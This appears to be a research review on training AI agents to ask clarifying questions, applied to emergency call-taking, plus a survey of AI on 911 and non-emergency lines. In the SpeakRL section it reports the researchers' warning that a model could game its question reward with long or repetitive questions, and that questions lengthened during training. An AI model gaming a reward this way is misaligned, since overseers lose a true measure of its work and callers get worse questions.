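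*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes into account how easily users can correct an answer. When correction was easy, the system often calculated that a question would add nothing. In a separate test on planning household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than a system that always asked. Models that simply reasoned before replying asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped.

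A language model played the user in these tests, and the researchers set the penalty for asking a question. The calculation also depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. If the model assigns no probability to "fifteen", the calculation gives no value to asking about it.

### Estimating whether a request is ambiguous

For a misheard word, a system can take *p* from the speech recogniser's confidence score, but for a sentence with two meanings it has to estimate *p* another way. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that a model can be unsure because the request is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the answer. Asking the user helps only with ambiguity. Even an ambiguous sentence may have one obvious reading. "She's from Boston", for example, could mean Boston, Georgia, but rarely does.

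Zhang and Choi's method has the model simulate asking the user a clarifying question and sample possible answers. It then calculates the entropy of the intended meanings, a measure of how evenly the possibilities are spread. The model should answer the request if entropy is low, meaning nearly all the simulated users intend the same thing, and ask if they split evenly. Zhang and Choi tested this by letting systems ask about only a fixed share of requests, so each system had to pick those where a question would help most. Their method did better than the alternatives in four of six combinations of model and task.

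Entropy doesn't account for the stakes, and neither does the uncertainty measure that would have put the question about the house first. Entropy also depends on what the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films will have no reason to ask which one the user means.

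To find out which meanings a model can recognise, Tang and colleagues ask it several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as one that names the 1967 film. The model then answers the new question several times, and the researchers keep the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. Two or more remaining answers suggest that the model should ask for clarification. The method identified the available answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

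A check like this reduces invented ambiguity, but it can't reveal a meaning the model has no information about. If a dispatch system's map is missing a second Alder Street across the county line, the system may estimate a near-zero chance of error even when the caller is on that street.

Some vague descriptions have no fixed set of meanings. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) estimate how many interpretations a word like "interesting" allows and use that estimate to decide when to ask for clarification. A caller's "a lot of blood" may need the same treatment, though Holter and colleagues worked with collections of text.

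### What too many questions cost

The 6 seconds in the Alder Street example cover only the time a question takes. Skantze's first experiment gives some evidence about a question's other effects. After each task, users rated how well they had done. Their ratings tended to be lower when the task had taken longer and when the operator had signalled a failure to understand more often. Neither the number of actual failures nor the recogniser's error rate made a measurable difference. Users said afterwards that the operator had almost always understood them.

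The study found a correlation across 40 conversations by eight pairs, so it can't prove that the signals caused the lower ratings. The ratings also reflected how people felt about the task. Hiding a failure to understand an address to keep the caller happy would be a mistake. The finding supports asking a specific new question more than it supports asking nothing.

Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. A call-taker who checks the spelling of a street while the caller is counting chest compressions may make the caller lose count.

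A second question about the same detail usually takes longer than the first and is less likely to work. The caller may be losing patience or hear the repetition as disbelief, and a recogniser that has just failed tends to fail again. If the delay rises from 6 to 15 seconds and *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 1.1% to 5%. A failed first check is a reason for more doubt, so a second one may still be worthwhile, but it should take a different form.

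None of these measurements comes from emergency callers. Someone reporting a fire will probably put up with more questions than someone booking a meeting room, who has little to lose by hanging up, but delay is also more dangerous for them.

### Who has to answer the questions

A rule based on the chance of error treats callers differently if the software makes more mistakes with some accents. Suppose the software gets 2% of house numbers wrong for one group of callers and 10% for another, and *r* is 0.3, so the threshold is 3.3%.

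| Callers | Real chance of error | Software's estimate | Asked? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 2% | 2% | No | 12 seconds |
| Second group, accurate estimate | 10% | 10% | Yes | 48 seconds |
| Second group, overconfident estimate | 10% | 2% | No | 60 seconds |

If the software is overconfident about the second group, it doesn't ask them to confirm the number, and more of them wait for an engine that has gone to the wrong house. If its estimate is accurate, they do better, but they all have to answer a question that the first group isn't asked, even though the software already had the number right for nine in ten of them. No published study seems to compare recognisers' confidence scores across accents, so a centre can't assume that its software's estimates are accurate.

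Bohus and Rudnicky's system also shows how much of this effort can be wasted. It rejected utterances with low confidence scores, but it had correctly understood about 40% of the utterances it rejected, so callers had to deal with misunderstandings that hadn't occurred.

The chance of repair can be unequal as well. Twelve of the 46 participants were non-native speakers, meaning that their first language was not North American English. The system misunderstood 22.5% of their turns and 9.8% of the native speakers' turns. When it chose its responses at random, it recovered from 34.4% of its failures with non-native speakers and 56.4% with native speakers. If *r* had those values on Alder Street, the threshold would be 2.9% for non-native speakers and 1.8% for native speakers. A system that followed the rule would therefore need more doubt about an address before checking it with non-native speakers,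 even though they were misunderstood more often.

The arithmetic is correct, but improving the system's repair would be better than asking these callers fewer clarification questions. When the human chose the responses, non-native speakers completed 57.4% of their bookings, up from 31.6%, while native speakers stayed at 85.2%. There were so few non-native speakers that the size of the gain is uncertain, but the better choices helped the people who were having the most trouble.

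Better repair would also narrow the gap between the two invented groups. If *r* were 0.9 for both, the threshold would fall to 1.1%. The software would then ask everyone, even the second group, for whom its overconfident estimate is 2%. The average loss would be about 7 seconds for the first group and 12 for the second, instead of 12 and 60.

A centre can also treat callers equally by reading back every address, regardless of the software's confidence. At 6 seconds a call, this adds 100 minutes of talk over 1,000 calls. Callers whom the software mishears more often would still have to correct it more often, and the read-back helps them only if the software then gets the correction right.

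## How can a language model be trained to ask better questions?

Ordinary preference training scores a chatbot's reply before the next turn in the conversation, which usually shows whether a question was worth asking. Raters read the conversation so far and rank several possible replies. For the Alder Street report, one reply might be "Engines are on their way to number fifteen" and another "Is the smoke at number fifteen, or next door to it?" The statement looks complete, while the question still needs an answer, and the rater can't see how the model would use it.

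Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer complete but presumptuous answers, which teaches models to assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. Deciding by majority vote among raters can make this worse. If six raters in ten take "football" to mean soccer, the soccer answer wins and the training data don't record the other four raters' interpretation. This explanation fits the earlier finding that preference training reduced grounding, although that experiment did not vary how raters judged the replies.

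### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues propose waiting two more turns before scoring. Each rater answers the clarifying question, reads the model's next reply, and judges whether it is the answer they wanted. The score is the share of users who end up satisfied:

score = users who got the answer they expected / all users

Zhang and colleagues use the example "Who is the highest paid football player?" Suppose that one user means soccer and another means American football.

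| Model's first reply | Soccer fan ends up with | American football fan ends up with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cristiano Ronaldo" | Ronaldo | Ronaldo | 1/2 |
| "Joe Burrow" | Burrow | Burrow | 1/2 |
| "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | Ronaldo | Burrow | 2/2 |
| "Do you mean a specific time period?" | Ronaldo | Ronaldo | 1/2 |

Both users answer "currently" to the question about the time period and both get the soccer player, so this sensible-sounding question scores no better than a guess. The method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer, which discourages questions that don't help.

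The researchers simulated the raters by taking questions that people had typed into Google, for which annotators had recorded several answers, and treating each answer as a separate user. They first trained three small models on about 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Each model then produced six candidate questions per request, and the researchers trained it on pairs of these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in a pair more probable and the other less probable.

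The table gives the results on 1,960 new questions. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the users' final answers matched the expected ones.

| Model | Answers directly | Asks, after learning from examples | Asks, after training on ordinary ratings | Asks, after training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
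| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring questions by outcome did 4 to 6 points better than using ordinary ratings, which came from a model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Because the ratings were only used to rank questions against other questions, the result shows that judging single replies is a poor way to pick a good question, but not that it makes models ask fewer questions.

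Asking also helped with questions that had only one answer, where there should have been nothing to clarify. Llama 3's score on these rose from 31.2 to 42.9. One possible reason is that GPT-4, which played the users in the test, could see the expected answer. The researchers threw out any reply that contained the answer, but GPT-4 could still have hinted at it.

The models in the table that ask for clarification do so on every question. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could choose, which asked for clarification on 56% to 61% of the questions and scored lower, at 24 to 29. Llama 2's choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when its direct answer would be right, which suggests that it had learned something about its own knowledge but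 little about ambiguity.

### Practising on whole conversations

An earlier method, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), had a model question a simulated user with hidden preferences, then trained the model on the questions that made a good final reply more likely. After two rounds, the trained model's replies were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify*, extended the idea to contrasts between right and wrong conversations. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts from recorded conversations in which the assistant either asked or answered. For each turn, a large model writes a losing reply that does the opposite. Training then goes through these steps:

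1. The model being trained writes its own reply.
2. If it answers when it should ask, or asks when it should answer, its reply becomes the new losing example.
3. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer.
4. If that answer is right, the whole exchange becomes the winning example. If it is wrong, the whole exchange becomes the losing one.
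5. DPO adjusts the model, and the process repeats.

In step 4, a question can lose even though asking was correct, because it led nowhere or because the model misused the reply.

One of the tests was PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts. A user might ask for "the recorded investment for Americas" when the table has one figure for leases and another for loans. The researchers trained a small model, Zephyr 7B, on just 50 conversations. All scores are out of 100.

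| Training | Choosing to ask or answer | Final answers | Final answers after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded replies | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| ACT without the model's own replies | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Most of the model's improvement in choosing when to ask came from learning from its own mistakes. Continuing the conversation mainly improved how the model used the reply. The overall quality of its answers barely changed, partly because most questions in PACIFIC are clear.

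ACT's advantage over imitation shrank as the data grew. With 250 conversations, ACT scored 89.6 on choosing whether to ask or answer, and imitation scored 86.9. On a reading-comprehension task, imitation was slightly better at choosing once it had 100 conversations. On a task of writing database queries, ACT with 250 conversations got 52.3% right, and imitation with all 14,000 examples got 63.1%. The method therefore looks most useful to someone with few suitable recordings. Labelling the turns need not be an obstacle, since Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human annotators 98.5% of the time on whether a turn was a question or an answer.

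### Rewarding the question itself

Training with ACT requires knowing the right final answer. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to reward the quality of each question. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many replies, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

Their training set contains about 25,000 synthetic dialogues, based on the MultiWOZ conversations about bookings and travel. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote these to make the user's request ambiguous, and the researchers kept only dialogues that reached the goal through clarification. The reward has two parts, neither of which depends on completing the booking. One part is for following a format, in which the model reasons privately and then asks a question. The other comes from a judge, also Claude Sonnet 4 in the main set-up, which scores the question on criteria such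 as relevance, clarity and whether it narrows the uncertainty.

The test did measure bookings. The agents talked to a simulated user whose goals they couldn't see.

| System | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B with instructions | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, imitation | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions | 44.1% | 6.3 |

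The agent that learned to ask finished more tasks in fewer turns, even counting the turns it spent on questions. But DPO scored only 0.4 points below SpeakRL, which is less than the variation between runs. For DPO, the researchers paired each successful dialogue with one in which the agent didn't ask and the task failed. Training on these pairs seems to have taught the model most of what SpeakRL's more elaborate reward did.

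SpeakRL has no penalty for unnecessary questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by asking long or repetitive ones. The format reward adds to the risk because the model gets the full reward only when it asks a question. The questions did get longer during training. The researchers regard this as a sign of richer questions, but a caller on a bad line might prefer a short one, such as "Which number?" The training and test dialogues also came from the same part of MultiWOZ, so the results may not apply to other kinds of conversation.

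### Telling the model what a question costs

The rule for when a question is worth its delay includes the cost of asking, and that cost changes with the situation. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that receives the cost as part of its instructions. It can ask a question, give one answer, or give an answer for each of several meanings. Its reward is

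reward = accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the final reply

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for each question, and β is the penalty for each word. A question that would raise expected accuracy from 50 to 60 is worth asking when α is 2 but not when α is 20. A question that would raise it from 50 to 90 is worth asking at either value of α.

In collaborative self-play, one copy of a model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B for both and had it practise on 1,776 trivia questions and, separately, on 3,744 questions from PACIFIC. The pair held 192 conversations per question, with penalties of various sizes. Rewarding the model when it correctly guesses a user's meaning could teach it to guess. To avoid this, the method averages each strategy's reward over all the possible meanings, picks the best strategy, and then trains the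 model on the most successful conversations that used it. The researchers repeated the cycle three times.

The trained model asked less as questions became more expensive. The table gives the share of trivia conversations in which each model asked something.

| Price of a question (α) | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
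| 0 | 55% | 34% | 24% |
| 2 | 43% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | 18% | 22% | 50% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions when they carried a higher penalty, although its instructions called for the opposite. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked fewer as the penalty rose, but it too often gave long replies covering several possible meanings.

On PACIFIC's ambiguous questions, the trained model earned an average reward of 54.3. Always asking earned 45.5 and never asking earned 42.4, but letting the untrained model choose whether to ask earned only 11.5. Picking the best strategy for each question in hindsight would have earned about 65.

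The model's averages were better than its individual decisions. When changing the penalty within the range of 0 to 20 changed the best strategy for a question, the model made the correct change 62% of the time on PACIFIC questions and 45% of the time on trivia questions.

### Paying separately for information and for timing

A model can ask at the right moment and still ask a useless question. *CIGAsk*, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026), has one reward for the timing of a question, one for its usefulness, and one for the correctness of the final answer.

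The reward for information compares how probable the right answer looks with and without the user's reply:

information gained = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model supplies the probabilities. In the Alder Street example, suppose this copy gives "fifteen" a probability of 40% before the model asks its question. If the caller's reply raises it to 90%, the gain is log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81. If the model asks "Can you tell me more?" and the caller only repeats that there is smoke, the probability stays at 40% and the gain is zero.

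The copy that scores the clarifying questions has to stay fixed, because a model that scored its own questions would keep changing the standard as it learned. When the model scored its own questions, it asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% when the fixed copy did the scoring.

The reward for timing uses labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear:

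| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, which has 15,087 training questions, about 16% of them ambiguous. GPT-4o played the user. The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 1,300 conversations, but it still never asked a clarifying question. They then removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed.

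| Rewards | Answer score | Answer score after a question | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 9% | 4% |
| Correct answer and information | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17% | 4% |
| Correct answer and timing | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87% | 26% |

When rewarded only for correct answers, the model asked for clarification on 9% of ambiguous questions, even though asking would often have helped it answer correctly. The timing reward made it ask more often, and the information reward made its questions more useful.

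Like a call-taker, a model can ask a general question ("Sorry?") or a specific one ("Which number?"). In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model working from instructions alone asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and got the right figure.

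Most questions in PACIFIC are clear, so the 26% in the last row means that most of the model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary. In 1,000 questions with the same mix, it would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones. Gemma 2 9B had a much better balance after the same training, asking for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between the two models may be chance.

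CIGAsk also scored higher than the published results for two other methods on the same underlying models, with 70.9 against 68.1 for ACT and 77.4 against 72.6 for collaborative self-play. These comparisons don't establish which method is best. ACT was trained on 250 conversations, while CIGAsk could draw on all 15,087 questions. The self-play score came from a test in which half the questions were ambiguous.

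### Knowing when to stop

A model may need to ask more than one question. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026), Khebour and Krishnaswamy studied how many questions a model asks before it acts. A shopper asks something like "What size is that jacket?" in a shop with several jackets, and the assistant has to work out which one the shopper means. It can ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price or position. A right answer adds 1 point to its score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

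With no training and no description of the task, Qwen2.5 7B asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none, and asked nothing in 74% of the cases that needed one. Most of its questions were offers to do something, such as add an item to the cart. It identified the right item 78.2% of the time, slightly less often than a version that never asked questions (79.2%).

The researchers then trained the model to imitate a program that had access to the right item and always asked the most useful next question. After this training, the model asked the right number of questions in 98% of the 2,483 test cases and averaged 0.938 points.

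Further reinforcement learning with two established methods made the model worse at timing its answers, especially when it needed two or three questions to work out what the shopper meant. It usually answered when it should have asked one more question. One of the methods, GRPO, gives a whole conversation a single score, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit. In one of the five GRPO training runs, the model stopped asking second questions almost entirely.

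Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, leaves the imitating model unchanged. At each turn, that model drafts a question and an answer, and a small added component chooses between them while tracking which items are still possible. BACE earned 0.940 points, about the same as imitation. It did most clearly better in cases that needed three or more questions, where it asked the right number and found the right item 56% of the time, against 48% for imitation. There were only 48 such cases, so the difference is four cases.

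More than 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item is possible. The rule is sensible with these rewards because a wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one. A question that settles the matter therefore raises the expected score when the chance of error is above 5%, and a guess between two jackets is wrong half the time. An emergency call-taker following the same rule would treat doubt about which of two neighbouring houses is smoking as seriously as doubt about the house number.

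The test also made it easy for the model to know when to ask a question, because it received a list of the items the shopper could mean, and the list had only one item when the request was clear. A call-taker has no such list and has to notice that "the house next door at fifteen Alder Street" could mean two houses.

### The caller who always answers

All of these methods use a program to answer the model's questions during training, and the program is very good at answering them. Zhang and colleagues give their simulated users the expected answer in advance. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scripted shopper always gives the exact detail requested. Li and colleagues tell GPT-4o what the user really meant and instruct it to answer only what the model asks, in under 20 words.

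Emergency callers differ from simulated users in ways that affect what a model would learn. In the Estonian calls, the largest groups of inadequate answers came from callers who didn't have the information or couldn't convey it. Callers in Perth tended to say "yes" when in doubt. A caller with limited English may answer "yes" to a question that offers two choices. The simulated conversations were also all in text, so nobody misheard anything.

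Training with the simulated user makes the decision rule overestimate how effective questions are. A model trained only with users who answer accurately has no incentive to check a "yes" or to rephrase a question after a poor reply.

CIGAsk's developers tested part of this by having weaker models play the user. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results hardly changed. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%, and its answer score fell from 79.5 to 67.7. Seven of the eight replies the researchers checked from the smaller model contradicted what the user was supposed to mean. For instance, when the assistant asked "Which expense?", the model answered research and development, but the user was supposed to mean selling and administrative costs.

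The assistant had evidently learned that questions were less worthwhile when the answers were unreliable. That was rational in training, but an agent that learned the same thing from confused callers would guess their addresses, even though these are the callers whose addresses most need checking.

The instructions for the simulated user can also bias the result. GPT-4o, playing the user, was instructed to push back on vague questions and make the assistant be specific. This was meant to stop the simulated user from giving everything away, but it also made open requests such as "Sorry?" fail more often than they would with people. A caller who hears "Sorry?" usually repeats the sentence, which may be all the call-taker needs.

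Cleaning up the training data also removes other conversational problems that a model could learn from. Berant and colleagues discarded conversations in which the simulated user ignored the assistant's answer. This makes sense for teaching a model to handle ambiguity, but call-takers have to deal with callers who ignore what they say.

A more realistic simulated caller could answer the wrong question, accept an incorrect read-back, fall silent, or not know the street. Developers would have to base the frequency of each behaviour on recorded calls, because otherwise the model would learn from another model's portrayal of a frightened person.

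### Training or instructions?

A centre that wants an agent to ask better questions could also prescribe them. The scaffold that Ray and Barres gave their voice agents raised success by 13 to 31 percentage points without training. But when CIGAsk's developers told an untrained model to ask a question before every answer, its score on PACIFIC fell from 31.2 to 17.7.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. An address is needed on nearly every call and is easy to get wrong, so a fixed instruction to check it is rarely a mistake. Most questions about company accounts are already clear, so a compulsory clarifying question only gets in the way. Instructions work well when someone can list in advance what needs checking. When the problem could be anywhere in the caller's report, a model has to judge for itself what to check.

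He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, compared training a model to make this kind of judgement with instructing it to do so. Their dataset, ClariEdge, has about 3,900 conversations, including 821 in which the last question looks ambiguous but isn't. For example, a user who has said they work in the Northeast division asks when "this division" is open. The table gives the share of each type of conversation that the models classified correctly.

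| Model | Ambiguous | Clear | Clear but looks ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, instructions | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, trained on ClariEdge | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o asked too little and GPT-5.6 Sol asked too much, while a far smaller model learned from examples to avoid both mistakes. Some of its success may come from learning this dataset's conventions. When two of the researchers independently labelled 20 of the deceptively clear questions, they disagreed on four, so the "correct" label is sometimes a matter of opinion. However, a trained model kept its lead in two subject areas outside the training data.

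A centre could combine instructions with training, prescribing a read-back of every address and using training for ambiguities that no script anticipates. Instructions are easier to inspect and change, since a supervisor can reword a step overnight, while a retrained model has to be tested again. Neither approach is enough for a voice agent that mishears the answer, and none of the training methods described here involved speech.

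### Turning call-takers' practices into training targets

Some practices of skilled call-takers closely match what these methods reward. The table also includes practices that none of the studies above trained a model to use, with a suggested way to reward each.

| What call-takers do | What training could reward | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Which number?" rather than "Sorry?" | A question whose answer makes the right reading more probable | Tried in text, by Li and colleagues |
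| Offer a choice of answers | A question that lists the plausible options | Tried in text, by He and colleagues |
| Use what the caller has already said | Not asking when an earlier turn settles the matter | Tried in text, by He and colleagues |
| Drop a repair that costs too much | Accuracy minus a price for each question | Partly tried, by Berant and colleagues |
| Offer a guess, such as "Fifty?" | A guess that brings a wrong reading to light | Proposal |
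| Check against an independent source | Finding a conflict between the caller's words and a map or phone record | Proposal |
| Reword a question that the caller didn't understand | A second question that succeeds where the first failed | Proposal |

He and colleagues match the form of the question to the number of possibilities. When there are two or three, the model lists each with a short answer. When there are roughly four to eight, it lists only the names, and when there are more, it asks an open question. GPT-5.6 Sol's questions left out about a quarter of the options the annotators had listed, compared with about a seventh for the trained model. On an emergency call, leaving out an option could push the caller towards a wrong answer.

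CIGAsk's information reward could in principle teach a model when to offer a guess, if the simulated callers sometimes accept a wrong one. If the agent asks "Fifty?" and a caller at number fifteen says "yes", the right answer becomes less probable and the question earns a negative reward. "Can you give me the number one digit at a time?" would earn a better reward with such callers. If simulated callers always objected to mistakes, the two questions would look equally good and the guess would be quicker.

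During training, an agent could check the caller's location against a map and their phone record, with a smaller penalty for checking than for asking the caller a question. Some of the records would have to be misleading, because if they always agreed with the true location, the agent would learn to trust every match.

Berant and colleagues' model weighs the penalty for asking a question before it asks, but it could ask only one per conversation, so it never had to decide whether to drop a point after a poor answer. Call-takers who mentioned a defibrillator and heard "A what?" had to make that decision while a patient was not receiving CPR. To train a model to make it, the penalty for each further turn would need to rise with the delay to the patient, and the penalty for leaving a point unclear would need to be far larger for an address than for a defibrillator.

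## What is known about AI in emergency call centres?

Emergency call centres use AI mainly to answer non-emergency lines, transcribe calls, translate messages and train staff. People still answer nearly all 911 calls. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), a US government overview, describes AI as a tool that centres are gradually adopting to support staff and that needs significant evaluation.

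It is unclear how many emergency call centres use AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating it. The figure comes from 740 emergency communications professionals who answered the State of AI in Public Safety survey. Carey summarises the survey without naming the organisation that ran it or explaining how it found the respondents, several of whom could work at the same centre. "Evaluating" could also mean only that staff had watched a sales demonstration, so the share of centres using AI daily may be far below 42%. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

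### Answering non-emergency lines

Many centres that answer 911 also answer a separate number for less urgent matters. The centre for Salt Lake County, Utah, receives about 850,000 calls a year, of which about 600,000 are not emergencies. Officials told KSL (*AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*) that about 70% of those 600,000 calls (420,000) are routine questions, such as when an office opens. The centre set 4 December 2026 as the launch date for an AI agent that answers such questions, supports 30 languages and sends information by text or email.

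In Lake County, Indiana, an AI agent called AVA took more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Lake County Emergency Communications, the county's call centre, answers more than 670,000 calls a year. AVA's total is about 5% of that yearly figure, but its share of calls since it started must be higher because it took them in less than a year.

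Dane County, Wisconsin, and Volusia County, Florida, also use agents called AVA. Dane County launched its agent, whose full name is the Aurelian Virtual Assistant, in August. It answers common questions and gathers the information needed to create a request for service (Dane County, 2026). A Volusia County official told FOX 35 that Ava asks every question a dispatcher would, and that staff then read the whole report (*Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*).

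An agent that takes reports has to get names and addresses right, which voice agents did badly in simulated calls. Mishearing is less serious when the caller is asking about office hours, because it only wastes their time.

More police services are adopting or considering AI for non-emergency calls. Ankeney (2026), in *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, reports that an agent named Ashley, powered by the police technology company Axon, will answer Boulder's non-emergency line. WHRO reports that police in Norfolk, Virginia, may also have AI answer such calls. In Canada, Halton Regional Police Service's *SARA AI* describes an agent that has greeted non-emergency callers since 2025 and asks them a few short questions before directing the call.

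Britain's 101 non-emergency police number receives about 20 million calls a year, and about 4 million of them are meant for other services, such as local councils. *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026) describes software whose main job is to send these callers to the right place without a call handler. During a pilot, it screened out someone reporting a missing umbrella.

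### How does a call reach a person?

People sometimes ring a non-emergency line about an emergency because they don't realise how serious it is or don't want to make a fuss. Every agent on such a line therefore needs a way to transfer these calls to the emergency line.

In Clark County, Washington, the AI system automatically transfers a caller who describes an emergency to a live call-taker. The information already gathered goes with the call, so the caller does not have to start again, according to *Meet AVA* from CRESA, the county's emergency centre. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, the triggers for a transfer include background disturbances, altercations and words such as "weapon", according to CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*. Salt Lake County's director told KSL that its agent is "very sensitive" to any sign of an emergency.

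Sensitive triggers send more routine calls to people, which is a reasonable trade-off for missing fewer emergencies. But a keyword works only if the caller says it and the software recognises it. The social worker outside Josh Powell's house began with "something really weird has happened", which contains no alarming word. A caller with limited English may not know the word "weapon", and speech recognition software that handles the caller's accent badly may not transcribe it.

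Passing the agent's notes to the call-taker saves repetition but can also pass on a mistake. If the caller said "fifteen Alder Street" and the agent wrote "50 Alder Street", the call-taker may treat the address as settled and go straight to questions about the fire. The caller then has no reason to repeat the number, so reading the address back after the transfer is still worth a few seconds.

### The 911 calls that AI answers in New Orleans

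New Orleans has let an AI agent answer some 911 calls since autumn 2023. A single car crash can bring in hundreds of calls, which leaves someone reporting a heart attack at the back of the queue. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), from the district that runs the centre, describes how the agent works:

1. Someone reports a crash and the centre notifies responders.
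2. Another 911 call comes in from within 200 metres of the crash while every operator is busy.
3. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about the crash at that location.
4. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person.
5. If the caller says "yes", the agent explains that the centre knows about the crash. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and says that others may hang up.

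GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* gives a slightly different account, in which anyone calling from within 200 metres goes straight to the agent. The district's director, Karl Fasold, estimates that the agent saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day at a centre about 40% short of full staffing.

The design avoids most of the difficulties of repair because the agent asks about only one thing, doesn't take down an address, and passes the call to a person if the answer is unclear. Its main weakness is a mistaken "yes". Callers tend to say "yes" when in doubt, and someone who has just seen a second crash around the corner could say it in good faith. The invitation to stay on the line gives another chance to catch the mistake, but only if the caller listens to it.

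The agent also answered the first two 911 calls about the Bourbon Street attack, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd, before passing them to a person. Fasold told GovTech that the incident was classified as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. If the agent works only after someone has reported a crash, it is unclear why it answered the first calls about the attack, unless it linked them to another crash nearby. A human call-taker might also have started with "hit-and-run" after hearing that a truck had struck people. Still, the episode shows that an unusual emergency can at first resemble the routine event that an agent handles.

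Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) quotes Fasold on why the district is willing to use AI more freely on its 311 information line: "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". That is true of a question about rubbish collection, but not of an emergency reported to 311 by mistake.

### What have these centres measured?

Most of the published figures describe how many calls a centre receives or how much work an agent saves.

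| Place | Status | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake County, Indiana | In service | More than 35,000 calls | Volume |
| Volusia County, Florida | In service | 98.5% of non-emergency reports "resolved" | Unclear |
| Salt Lake County, Utah | Launch set for 4 December 2026 | 600,000 non-emergency calls a year | Demand |
| Halton, Canada | In service | More than 160,000 non-emergency calls a year | Demand |
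| New Orleans | In service for some 911 calls | At least two hours saved a day | Estimated workload |
| UK police 101 line | Piloted, now being introduced | Up to £8.5 million saved a year | Forecast savings |

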